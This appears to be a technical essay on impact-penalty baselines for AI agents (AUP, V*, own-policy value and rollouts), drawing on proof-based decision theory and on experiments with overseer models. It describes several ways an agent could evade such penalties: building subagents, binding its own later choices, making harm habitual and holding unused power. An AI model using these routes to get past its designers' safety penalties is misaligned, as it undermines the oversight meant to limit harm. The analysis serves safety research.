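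A proof of this kind is called spurious. It is valid, and S is true, but only because the agent acts on it. The statement about the 10 gives no information about what the agent would have got. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with pointing out the problem, describes an agent that checks every proof it receives from a separate proof searcher. A malicious searcher can still make the agent choose badly by supplying a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid.

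An own-behaviour baseline is especially exposed to this problem, since it always depends on what would follow if the agent did ∅, which the agent often will not do. In Case A with ω lowered to 0.5, the penalty is at most 0.5, so the agent presses whatever D is, and PA proves that it presses. PA therefore also proves "if the agent waits now, the auxiliary return will be r" for every number r. The correct r is 0.9, because the agent would press one step later, and the correct penalty is 0.05. If the designer's software stops at the first proof it finds, and that proof gives r as 0, the penalty is 0.5.

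The four solutions for the button avoided this problem because they forced the wait by a causal intervention and used □ only for the agent's behaviour afterwards. They never had to derive in PA what follows from a wait.

### Changing the order of the search

The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it compares two statements, at least one of which is about an action it doesn't take. A modal version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent acts as though it were choosing its whole policy in advance, avoids this comparison. *Third-person counterfactuals* describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome through its possible actions. As soon as it finds a proof that an action leads to the outcome, it takes that action. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

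When the agent chooses between $5 and $10, the best outcome is getting $10, and PA easily proves that taking the $10 leads to it. A proof that taking the $5 leads to $10 cannot mislead the agent, because if the agent acted on it, it would take the $5 and get $5, and PA would have proved something false. When an agent acts on a statement about an action, it makes the statement's condition true, so the statement cannot be true merely because its condition is false.

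In the button example, modal UDT gives different results from the four solutions. Suppose the agent can either press at once or never press, ω is again 5, and D is calculated from the policy the agent actually follows. In Case A, PA proves that pressing leads to 0.5 and never pressing leads to 0, so the agent presses. In Case B, it never presses, like any agent that treats D as changing with its policy. It gets the better of the two policies' results, and the designer's calculation of D is correct, but never pressing is still not a fixed point.

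The order of the search can also determine which fixed point results. Suppose the designer who calculates v from proofs looks for proofs of both p and ¬p, and assumes that v is 0.5 if there is neither. In Case A, pressing is worthwhile only if v is above 8/9, so the agent refrains when there is no proof. If the designer's software looks for a proof of p first, the equation is p ↔ □p, and the agent presses. If it looks for a proof of ¬p first, the equation is p ↔ (¬□¬p ∧ □p), which makes p false at world 0 and then at every higher world, so the agent never presses. The order matters even though PA is consistent and never proves both p and ¬p, because both proofs exist at world 0, and world 0 determines the worlds above it.

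### Counterfactuals that fail visibly

*Third-person counterfactuals* also proposes a test for someone judging an agent from outside, as the designer of a penalty does. By this test, an action leads to an outcome if the formal system proves "if the agent takes this action, the outcome follows" and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. The test returns an error if the system proves that the agent avoids the action (not enough counterfactuals) or proves no outcome for it (an ambiguous counterfactual). When every action has an outcome that passes the test, modal UDT provably chooses the best action by this standard.

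For the button with ω at 0.5, PA proves that the agent doesn't wait, so the test returns an error for ∅. An error is safer than an arbitrary penalty, but the designer still has no baseline.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that removes errors of this kind. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. If PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because the agent would then make the proved statement false. There is therefore no action that PA can prove the agent won't take, and no statement about an action is true merely because PA has ruled the action out.

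Nesov's rule gives the button a baseline, but the wrong one. The agent with ω at 0.5 would press in any case, so under the rule it presses unless PA proves that it presses. Its equation is p ↔ ¬□p, and it waits only at world 0. Since p describes the agent's behaviour at every step, an agent that waits now also waits at all later steps. PA therefore proves "if the agent waits now, the auxiliary return will be 0", and does not prove this for any other return. This conditional passes the test for a genuine counterfactual and produces a penalty of 0.5. The penalty should be 0.05, because the real agent, if held back for one step, would press at the next.

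The post includes an example in which its own definition gives an intuitively wrong answer. A reader suggested trying PA first and moving on to PA+1 and stronger systems when the answer is ambiguous. That would not help with the button example, because PA gives a definite answer there.

### Explicit self-pointers

In another proposal, the agent's program receives a pointer to the agent as an input instead of referring to itself directly. To evaluate an action, the program constructs a substitute agent that takes this action in the present situation and otherwise behaves like the original. It then looks for proofs about what happens to the substitute. In the choice between $5 and $10, the substitute that takes the $10 gets $10. Its choice doesn't depend on any proof, so the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

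In the button example, the substitute waits once and then behaves like the agent. With ω at 0.5, it presses the button at the next step, the auxiliary return is 0.9, and the penalty is correctly 0.05. One commenter objected that this is basically a causal intervention and may fail on the harder problems that proof-based decision theory was meant to solve. The objection matters less for an impact penalty, because Q^π(s,∅) was already an intervention of this kind. For the same reason, the pointer leaves Cases A and B unchanged.

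*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests keeping the agent's source code out of the axioms so that the proof search cannot predict what the agent will do, but acknowledges that this brings back the Cartesian separation between the agent and the rest of the world. This approach would hardly suit an own-behaviour baseline, whose whole purpose is to predict the agent.

Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* describes spurious proofs as a specific bug that arises because people used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", a substitute whose limits are unsurprising. Soares and Fallenstein think a decision theory for agents inside their environment needs logically impossible suppositions, and they examine both causal graphs and proof search as ways to formalise them. The button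 example supports the first view for a single forced wait, where an intervention is enough, but supports the second for what comes after the wait, because the designer then needs a fact about the agent's own program.

### Computing the answer

No program can decide in general whether PA proves a given sentence, but a program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. So if the agent's behaviour follows from modal equations, a designer doesn't have to search for proofs. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate source code into these equations. The designer writes a modal formula for what the code does, checks that PA proves the equivalence, and applies the fixed-point theorem. Two of the researchers behind FairBot wrote a program that computes what modal agents do to each other, and *A primer on provability logic* reports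 that it was efficient enough to check the examples in their paper.

The translation works for the button because a single yes-or-no sentence determines v. An agent that may behave differently at every step of an endless episode would need a sentence for each step. A natural way to express the rule for all of them is to add the quantifier "for every step n" to the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the straightforward version of GL with such quantifiers lacks the fixed-point property, and that the principles of provability in that language have no reasonable axiomatisation.

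An agent that runs in practice must limit its search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues describe a FairBot that examines every proof up to a length N and still cooperates with itself if N is large enough, because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch's paper proves such a theorem for agents with limited resources. Searching every proof up to a given length can be hopelessly slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, and interesting proofs are much longer than 100 symbols.

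A limit on proof length also changes the problem in Case B. Under the idle default, the agent searches for a proof, at most N symbols long, that it presses. It finds none and presses. Because the search is now finite, PA proves that the agent presses, for example by going through the search step by step, but the proof is longer than N symbols. Anyone with more computing time than the agent's designer can therefore prove that the penalty should have been 5.

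A comment on *A simple approach to 5-and-10* considers three ways to end the agent's search for proofs. If the agent stops at the first proof, the five-and-ten problem comes back. If it examines all proofs up to some length, nobody knows whether the problem comes back. If it examines all proofs without a limit, it needs a halting oracle, which can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

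Barasz and colleagues list probabilistic reasoning among their open problems, and expect it to bring in the complications of bargaining, because agents could then randomise. Reflective oracles and logical inductors are two ways to introduce probabilities. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, by simulating a market in which traders bet on the statements.

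*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how spurious counterfactuals reappear with logical inductors. A trader bets that a certain action would have a bad result. The agent sees the market price and avoids the action, so the market never tests the bet. The trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round. The post suggests a possible remedy: the agent could take every action with some small probability, so that it collects data about actions it normally avoids. The post describes this as the counterpart of playing chicken.

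Exploration of this kind would help an agent that avoids the $10, because it would get 10 the first time it took the $10 by chance. It doesn't help the idle agent in Case A when ω is 5. If that agent presses at random 1% of the time, v rises from 0 to only 0.09, and the penalty for pressing is about 4.6. Each trial press then earns about −3.6, which confirms that pressing is bad for an agent that nearly always waits.

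## What the agent has reason to do under an own-behaviour baseline

Even if the definition is consistent, the penalty may not restrain the agent. We assume below that a designer has chosen a fixed point and that the agent follows it. The worked figures use γ = 0.9 and are invented unless attributed to a source.

### Harm the agent was going to do anyway

In Case A, the penalty for pressing the button was 0.5 for an agent that would otherwise have pressed it one step later, and 5 for an agent that would never have pressed it. The button is harmless, but the same arithmetic applies to a vase. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, breaking it earns a task reward of 6, and the weight ω is 1. An agent that would otherwise leave the vase alone loses an auxiliary return of 10 by breaking it, so the penalty exceeds the reward and the agent leaves it alone. An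 agent that would otherwise break the vase at the next step loses only one step's auxiliary reward by breaking it now, so it gains a net 6 − 1 = 5 and breaks it. Both policies are therefore fixed points, since an agent has reason to follow whichever one is its baseline.

In general, if an act changes the auxiliary return by h, and the agent would otherwise do it n steps later, then

D = h × (1 − γ^n)

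The sooner the agent would have done the harm anyway, the smaller the penalty for doing it now. The penalty also depends on the length of a time step. If the robot with the one-use button made ten decisions in the time it now takes to make one, the discount factor per step would be about 0.99. D for an agent about to press would fall from 0.1 to about 0.01, and the weight needed to deter it would rise from 10 to about 95.

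V* also gives a low penalty to acts that a hypothetical maximiser of R would soon perform itself. D for pressing the button was only 0.1 under V* because the maximiser would press it at the next step. But the maximiser would never break the vase, so D for breaking it is 10 under V* whatever the real agent intends. V^π, by contrast, gives a low penalty to anything the agent is about to do, including destroying what R was chosen to protect.

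Turner thought that the choice of the baseline action ∅ hardly mattered for his equation 5, and that even a randomly selected action would work. He made an exception for a baseline action that systematically improves the agent's ability to earn its reward. An agent's own plan is likely to do that, because the agent chose the plan for the reward it brings.

The penalty can also discourage an agent from preventing damage it would otherwise cause. Suppose the agent that would break the vase at the next step instead locks it in a cabinet, where it will stay whole. The auxiliary return is now 10, whereas waiting would have given 1, so D is 9. Penalising only decreases in auxiliary return would remove this penalty, but also the penalty on gaining power.

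Krakovna's red-light example shows an advantage of the own-behaviour baseline over inaction rollouts. A car must accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. An inaction rollout therefore penalises the car for accelerating, whether or not it later stops. By the time the car reaches the light, running the light is the default, so the car incurs no further penalty for hitting the pedestrian and probably incurs one for braking. If the rollout follows the car's own policy, a car that will brake in time incurs no penalty for a collision that isn't going to happen. But a car that will run the light incurs only a small penalty for accelerating, because its policy would have made it accelerate one step later anyway.

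The penalty mostly keeps the agent doing what it already does. This is useful if the agent starts from a policy known to be harmless, because the first harmful departure incurs the full penalty. But the penalty gives an agent that starts from a harmful policy little reason to stop following it.

### What a subagent still has to avoid

The rollout version has another weakness once the agent builds a subagent. Armstrong argues that, after building it, the agent takes only the noop action ∅, because this brings every later penalty to zero. Its actual policy is then the noop policy, so a rollout of the actual policy is an inaction rollout. The subagent is therefore in effect subject to an inaction baseline from the moment it is created.

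That is still a restriction, but a weaker one than the agent had before. In Armstrong's original example, the penalty based on the red button keeps an agent acting on its own from pressing the button and from gaining the ability to teleport. The subagent may gain that ability, but it may not use it, or any other means, to press the button.

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna questioned how much the subagent escapes the penalty. She argued that, when the penalty includes rollouts, the agent in Armstrong's original example escapes it because R rewarded only the agent's own press of the red button and the subagent never went there. If R counted anyone's press and the subagent did press the button, the rollout would contain that press and the agent would be penalised for building the subagent. She also suggested that designers could choose auxiliary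 rewards that any active subagent would trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

Armstrong answered that this would require designers to identify subagents in general, which he thought impossible. Krakovna replied that they need only recognise the starting state. Armstrong's second answer, which is harder to rebut, was that penalising the agent for building a subagent is not enough unless the penalty exceeds that for whatever else the agent might usefully do. Doing nothing for ever would always incur a smaller penalty, but designers want the agent to act and will set the penalty's weight accordingly. Building a subagent brings later penalties to zero, and a capable subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary rewards very finely. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters, and added that the agent may find switching to an inaction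 baseline attractive in itself, because the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise it at every turn of a winding road.

Numbers help to separate the two positions. Take the agent that stands two turns from the red button and switches on a subagent, which idles for two turns and presses the button on the third. Without the subagent, V* stays at 0.81. With it, V* is 0.81, 0.81 and 0.9 over the first three states, and then 0 because the button is used up. The rollout value is

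0.1 × (0.81 + 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.9) = 0.227

and D for switching on the subagent is 0.81 − 0.227 = 0.583. Krakovna is right that an inaction rollout detects this subagent. If the subagent went to the blue button instead and never affected V*, both rollout values would be 0.81 and D would be 0, which is Armstrong's case.

Gurkenglas argued that the rollout version is not an inaction baseline and matches one only on the first step. With rollouts, Gurkenglas said, the two courses of events being compared always diverge at the agent's latest action, while under a true inaction baseline they diverge once, at the beginning. Armstrong replied that the difference disappears in this case because the agent only does ∅ from then on.

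For the subagent that presses the red button, an inaction baseline that starts when the agent switches the subagent on would penalise the agent repeatedly. D is 0.09 in the third state and 0.81 in every later one, which gives a discounted total of 5.98. The rollout penalty applies once and is 0.583. Most of the difference comes from the factor 1 − γ in the definition of the rollout value, which reduces 5.98 to 0.598. The rest arises because the brief rise in V* to 0.9 cancels part of the later loss. Armstrong's *(In)action rollouts* contains a stricter measure that takes the absolute difference at each step before adding, and it gives the full 0.598. So Gurkenglas is right about when the penalty applies, and Armstrong is right that it counts much the same effects.

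There is a more serious gap in the argument if "actual policy" has its usual meaning of a rule for every state. In the state where the subagent is still switched off, the agent's rule is to switch it on. If the agent does ∅ there, the rollout of its own policy has it switch the subagent on one step later. The rollout value after ∅ is then

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.227 = 0.285

and D is only 0.058, a tenth of the previous figure. Armstrong's equivalence holds if the rollout repeats the sequence of actions that the agent will take after building the subagent, which are all ∅. If the rollout consults the agent's rule afresh in each state, the agent was going to build the subagent anyway, and building it now hardly counts.

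Krakovna doubted that a subagent could evade the penalty so easily under a fixed rollout policy. It would have to keep the maximiser's prospects at their baseline values for every auxiliary reward and every moment at which the maximiser might take over, and she could not see how it could do so without staying idle. Armstrong replied that this depends on how early the subagent can tell that the agent is not following the assumed policy, so the scheme favours subagents that quickly gain control of the rewards. If the rollout uses the agent's own policy, the subagent loses this early warning, though it would still notice a takeover by the maximiser.

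V^π makes the weaker restriction general. The agent may acquire any power it does not use, like Turner's agent with the idle conglomerate, so it does not need a subagent to hold that power. This removes a reason for elaborate evasions, but the unused power becomes dangerous if the agent's policy later changes.

### Limiting one's own later choices

An agent is time-inconsistent if it can gain by restricting what it can do later. Armstrong regards this as a fault because an environment can extract reward from such an agent and give nothing in return. He showed that AUP can make an agent time-inconsistent. His example is a robot seven steps from a red button, which carries the auxiliary reward.

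The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes three squares north of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps. Each time the robot moves nearer to the red button or further from it, V* changes and the robot incurs a penalty. But suppose the robot first takes a free action that blocks itself from moving south for a number of turns. The quickest way to the red button is then to stand above it until the block ends and walk south. Passing by no longer changes V*, so the robot incurs one penalty for the block and none for the walk.

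The figures here come from Armstrong's formulas, with a task reward of 2, an auxiliary reward of 1 and a weight of 1. The formulas do not discount the penalties.

| Plan | Discounted task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block south for 40 turns, then direct route | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Block south for 12 turns, then direct route | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

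Armstrong considered blocks of more than 30 turns. With a discount factor of 0.95, a block that long would lose the agent more than it saves, but a block of 12 turns is better than the unblocked direct route at any discount factor below 1.

People usually restrict their later choices to guard against temptation, as when someone leaves a credit card at home. The robot is not tempted, because it would never have gone south even without the restriction. It restricts only what the hypothetical maximiser could do in its place.

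Shah observed that AUP gives the agent a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Agents with such rewards are normally time-consistent. He explained that the robot is an exception because the example leaves the block out of the model of the environment but still lets it affect the penalty. If the model includes the block, the state must include whether the robot can move south. The agent is then technically time-consistent, but its reward depends on whether its own options are restricted, which designers presumably do not want.

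In a follow-up, Armstrong attributed the problem to the optimisation inside V*. A penalty that doesn't optimise over the agent's possible actions is an ordinary reward function of the present and previous states, so it gives the agent no reason to tamper with its later choices. He called the result only "kinda" time-consistent, because an agent can always put itself into a state where moving south has no effect, which amounts to the same restriction.

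V^π involves no imagined optimiser, so the robot no longer has a reason to block itself. Because it never intends to press the red button, V^π is 0 wherever it walks, so it takes the direct route and gets the full 0.86. But V^π depends on the policy as well as the state, so Armstrong's result does not cover it. The agent can now gain by changing what it would do after waiting.

In Case B, with ω = 5, an agent that could freely bind itself never to press later could press now without penalty, as it could with a label that referred to the clock. In Case A, the idle agent would have reason to bind itself to press at the next step, because pressing now would then be worth 0.5 instead of −4.

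Shah's distinction matters even more here. Suppose binding is an ordinary action that takes a step, so that the penalty applies to it. In Case A, binding raises the auxiliary return from 0 to 0.9, and the penalty of 4.5 is far more than the agent can earn afterwards. In Case B, suppose the agent that presses with probability 1/41 binds itself so that it can press only once, at the next step. This raises v from 0.2 to 1, and the penalty of 4 exceeds the discounted reward of 0.9. The penalty therefore prevents the trick when binding is part of the modelled world, but not when the agent can bind itself by a change of mind that the model leaves out.

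A reader of Armstrong's post suggested leaving the calculation to an outside evaluator that would ignore any restrictions the agent had placed on itself. The reader then noted that if the evaluator did consider those restrictions, the agent could announce that it would always follow the policy with the least penalty. An evaluator that believed this would drop every other action from its calculation, and the penalty would shrink. Under V^π, the evaluator has to accept such an announcement if it is true, because V^π measures the agent's future behaviour.

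### Experiments on neighbouring penalties

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with an own-behaviour baseline. Existing experiments test penalties that use inaction, the starting state or some other designated reference as the baseline.

The early experiments took place in small gridworlds. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work on DeepMind's safety research blog, reports a comparison in the sushi conveyor belt gridworld. With the starting state as baseline, both AUP and relative reachability made the agent interfere. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state, did not. This was hardly a success, because the agent could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and in effect only penalised movement.

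In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested an agent in SafeLife, which has large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent preserved its ability to pursue a single randomly generated reward function, and it completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. This result is evidence for V* with one auxiliary reward, but it provides little evidence about V^π, under which the reason for using random reward functions no longer holds.

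Recent work has taken the idea to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces Q-values with scores that several weaker models, called overseers, give to each available action. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from the scores of a designated baseline action. The weight, written λ, changes after every step:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious when harm exceeds α and less cautious after harmless steps.

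One test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions for reward, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each checking for one kind of ethical violation, such as dishonesty. Since the games have no noop, the baseline in each state was the action with the fewest ethical violations. Results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

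| Method | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Penalty with a 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The penalty cut violations by about half in the first game and by nearly three quarters in the second, where it also reduced the reward by about a quarter. But Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and its counts determined both the baseline action and the results. The test therefore shows that the penalty can steer an agent towards an action somebody has already labelled as safest, but not that it prevents harms nobody thought to label, which was the original purpose of AUP.

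A gridworld experiment in the same paper compares the adjustable weight with ordinary AUP. An agent crosses a grid of 10 by 12 squares where eight species live, many in summer and few in winter, and it does harm by entering an occupied square. Over 70 steps in summer, AUP with a fixed weight of 0.2 did more harm than the adjustable version (88 against 61) and stood still for up to 24 steps in a row, against 14. In winter, the fixed version did less harm (19 against 55) but visited only 19 squares, against 36. These results come from single paths with one choice of fixed weight, so they illustrate how a fixed weight can be wrong in both seasons but don't measure how often that happens.

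The adjustable method has a proof that the average rate of harm ends up at or below the target. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that every other action has a positive penalty, so a large enough λ always forces the agent back to the baseline. An own-behaviour baseline can violate both assumptions. The agent's usual action may be harmful, and in Case B an agent that never presses faces no penalty for pressing, however large λ is.

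In a separate test on coding tasks, four ways of choosing the baseline action gave similar results. One was to choose the action with the lowest penalty. Taken literally, that rule is as circular as the truth-teller, because the penalty is measured from the baseline, so any action chosen as the baseline has a penalty of zero. The rule picks out an action only if the penalty is first calculated from some other baseline.

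*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* has the agent estimate the value of each action in imagined situations before acting, but it too measures side effects against stepwise inaction.

### Reward as a goal and reward as training

Most of the arguments so far assume an agent that knows its penalised reward and plans to maximise it. Turner later added a warning about this way of thinking to the top of his 2020 post. He wrote that treating a reward function as the specification of an agent's goal is a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of how AI works. In many cases a reward signal acts more like a learning rate for each piece of experience. It determines how strongly training reinforces what the system has just done, and the trained system need not have the reward as its goal.

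If Turner is right, the arguments about subagents are somewhat weaker. Training can reinforce building a carefully programmed subagent only if the system builds one, and a system that does not care about its penalty has no reason to look for the loophole.

The warning doesn't solve the problem of harm that the agent was going to do anyway, because that problem requires no planning. Under the own-behaviour penalty, a system that usually breaks the vase receives 5 each time, so training strengthens the habit. If the system usually leaves the vase alone, it receives −4 when it does break it, and training makes breaking it less likely. An experiment would therefore have to train the same system from several starting policies, since a single run could make the penalty look either excellent or useless.

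The warning doesn't apply in the same way to the method with overseers. In that method, the penalty is part of the rule that selects each action while the system is in use, so it affects behaviour whatever goals the underlying model has learned.

### The baselines compared

A fixed reference policy avoids the dependence on the agent's habits, and it can be something other than doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a proposal of this kind that Kosoy made in 2021, for agents that can hand any decision to a human. It compares an agent's performance with the expected performance of an agent that always hands decisions over. Although the proposal measures performance rather than impact, a designer could use the same policy as the baseline of an impact penalty. This baseline would be circular only if the human's decisions depended on what the agent was expected to do.

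In the table, the fixed reference policy supplies the rollout, and the hypothetical maximiser still takes over afterwards.

| Version | What it measures | Is it circular? | How an agent can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical maximiser (V*) | How much R the agent could obtain | No, unless the environment reacts to which action is best for R | Restrict its own later options, or build a subagent that holds back only when the agent pursues R |
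| Own-policy value (V^π) | How much R will come about while the agent does its task | Yes | Make the harm habitual, keep power in reserve, or change what it would do after a wait |
| Own-policy rollout | How much R a maximiser could obtain if it took over at some point in the agent's planned future | Yes | Plan to do the same thing a step later anyway, or build a subagent that gains power without changing V* |
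| Fixed reference policy | How much R a maximiser could obtain after the reference policy has run for some time | No, if the designer chooses the policy beforehand and nothing in the environment reacts to which action is best for R | Build a subagent that behaves well only while the agent follows the reference policy |
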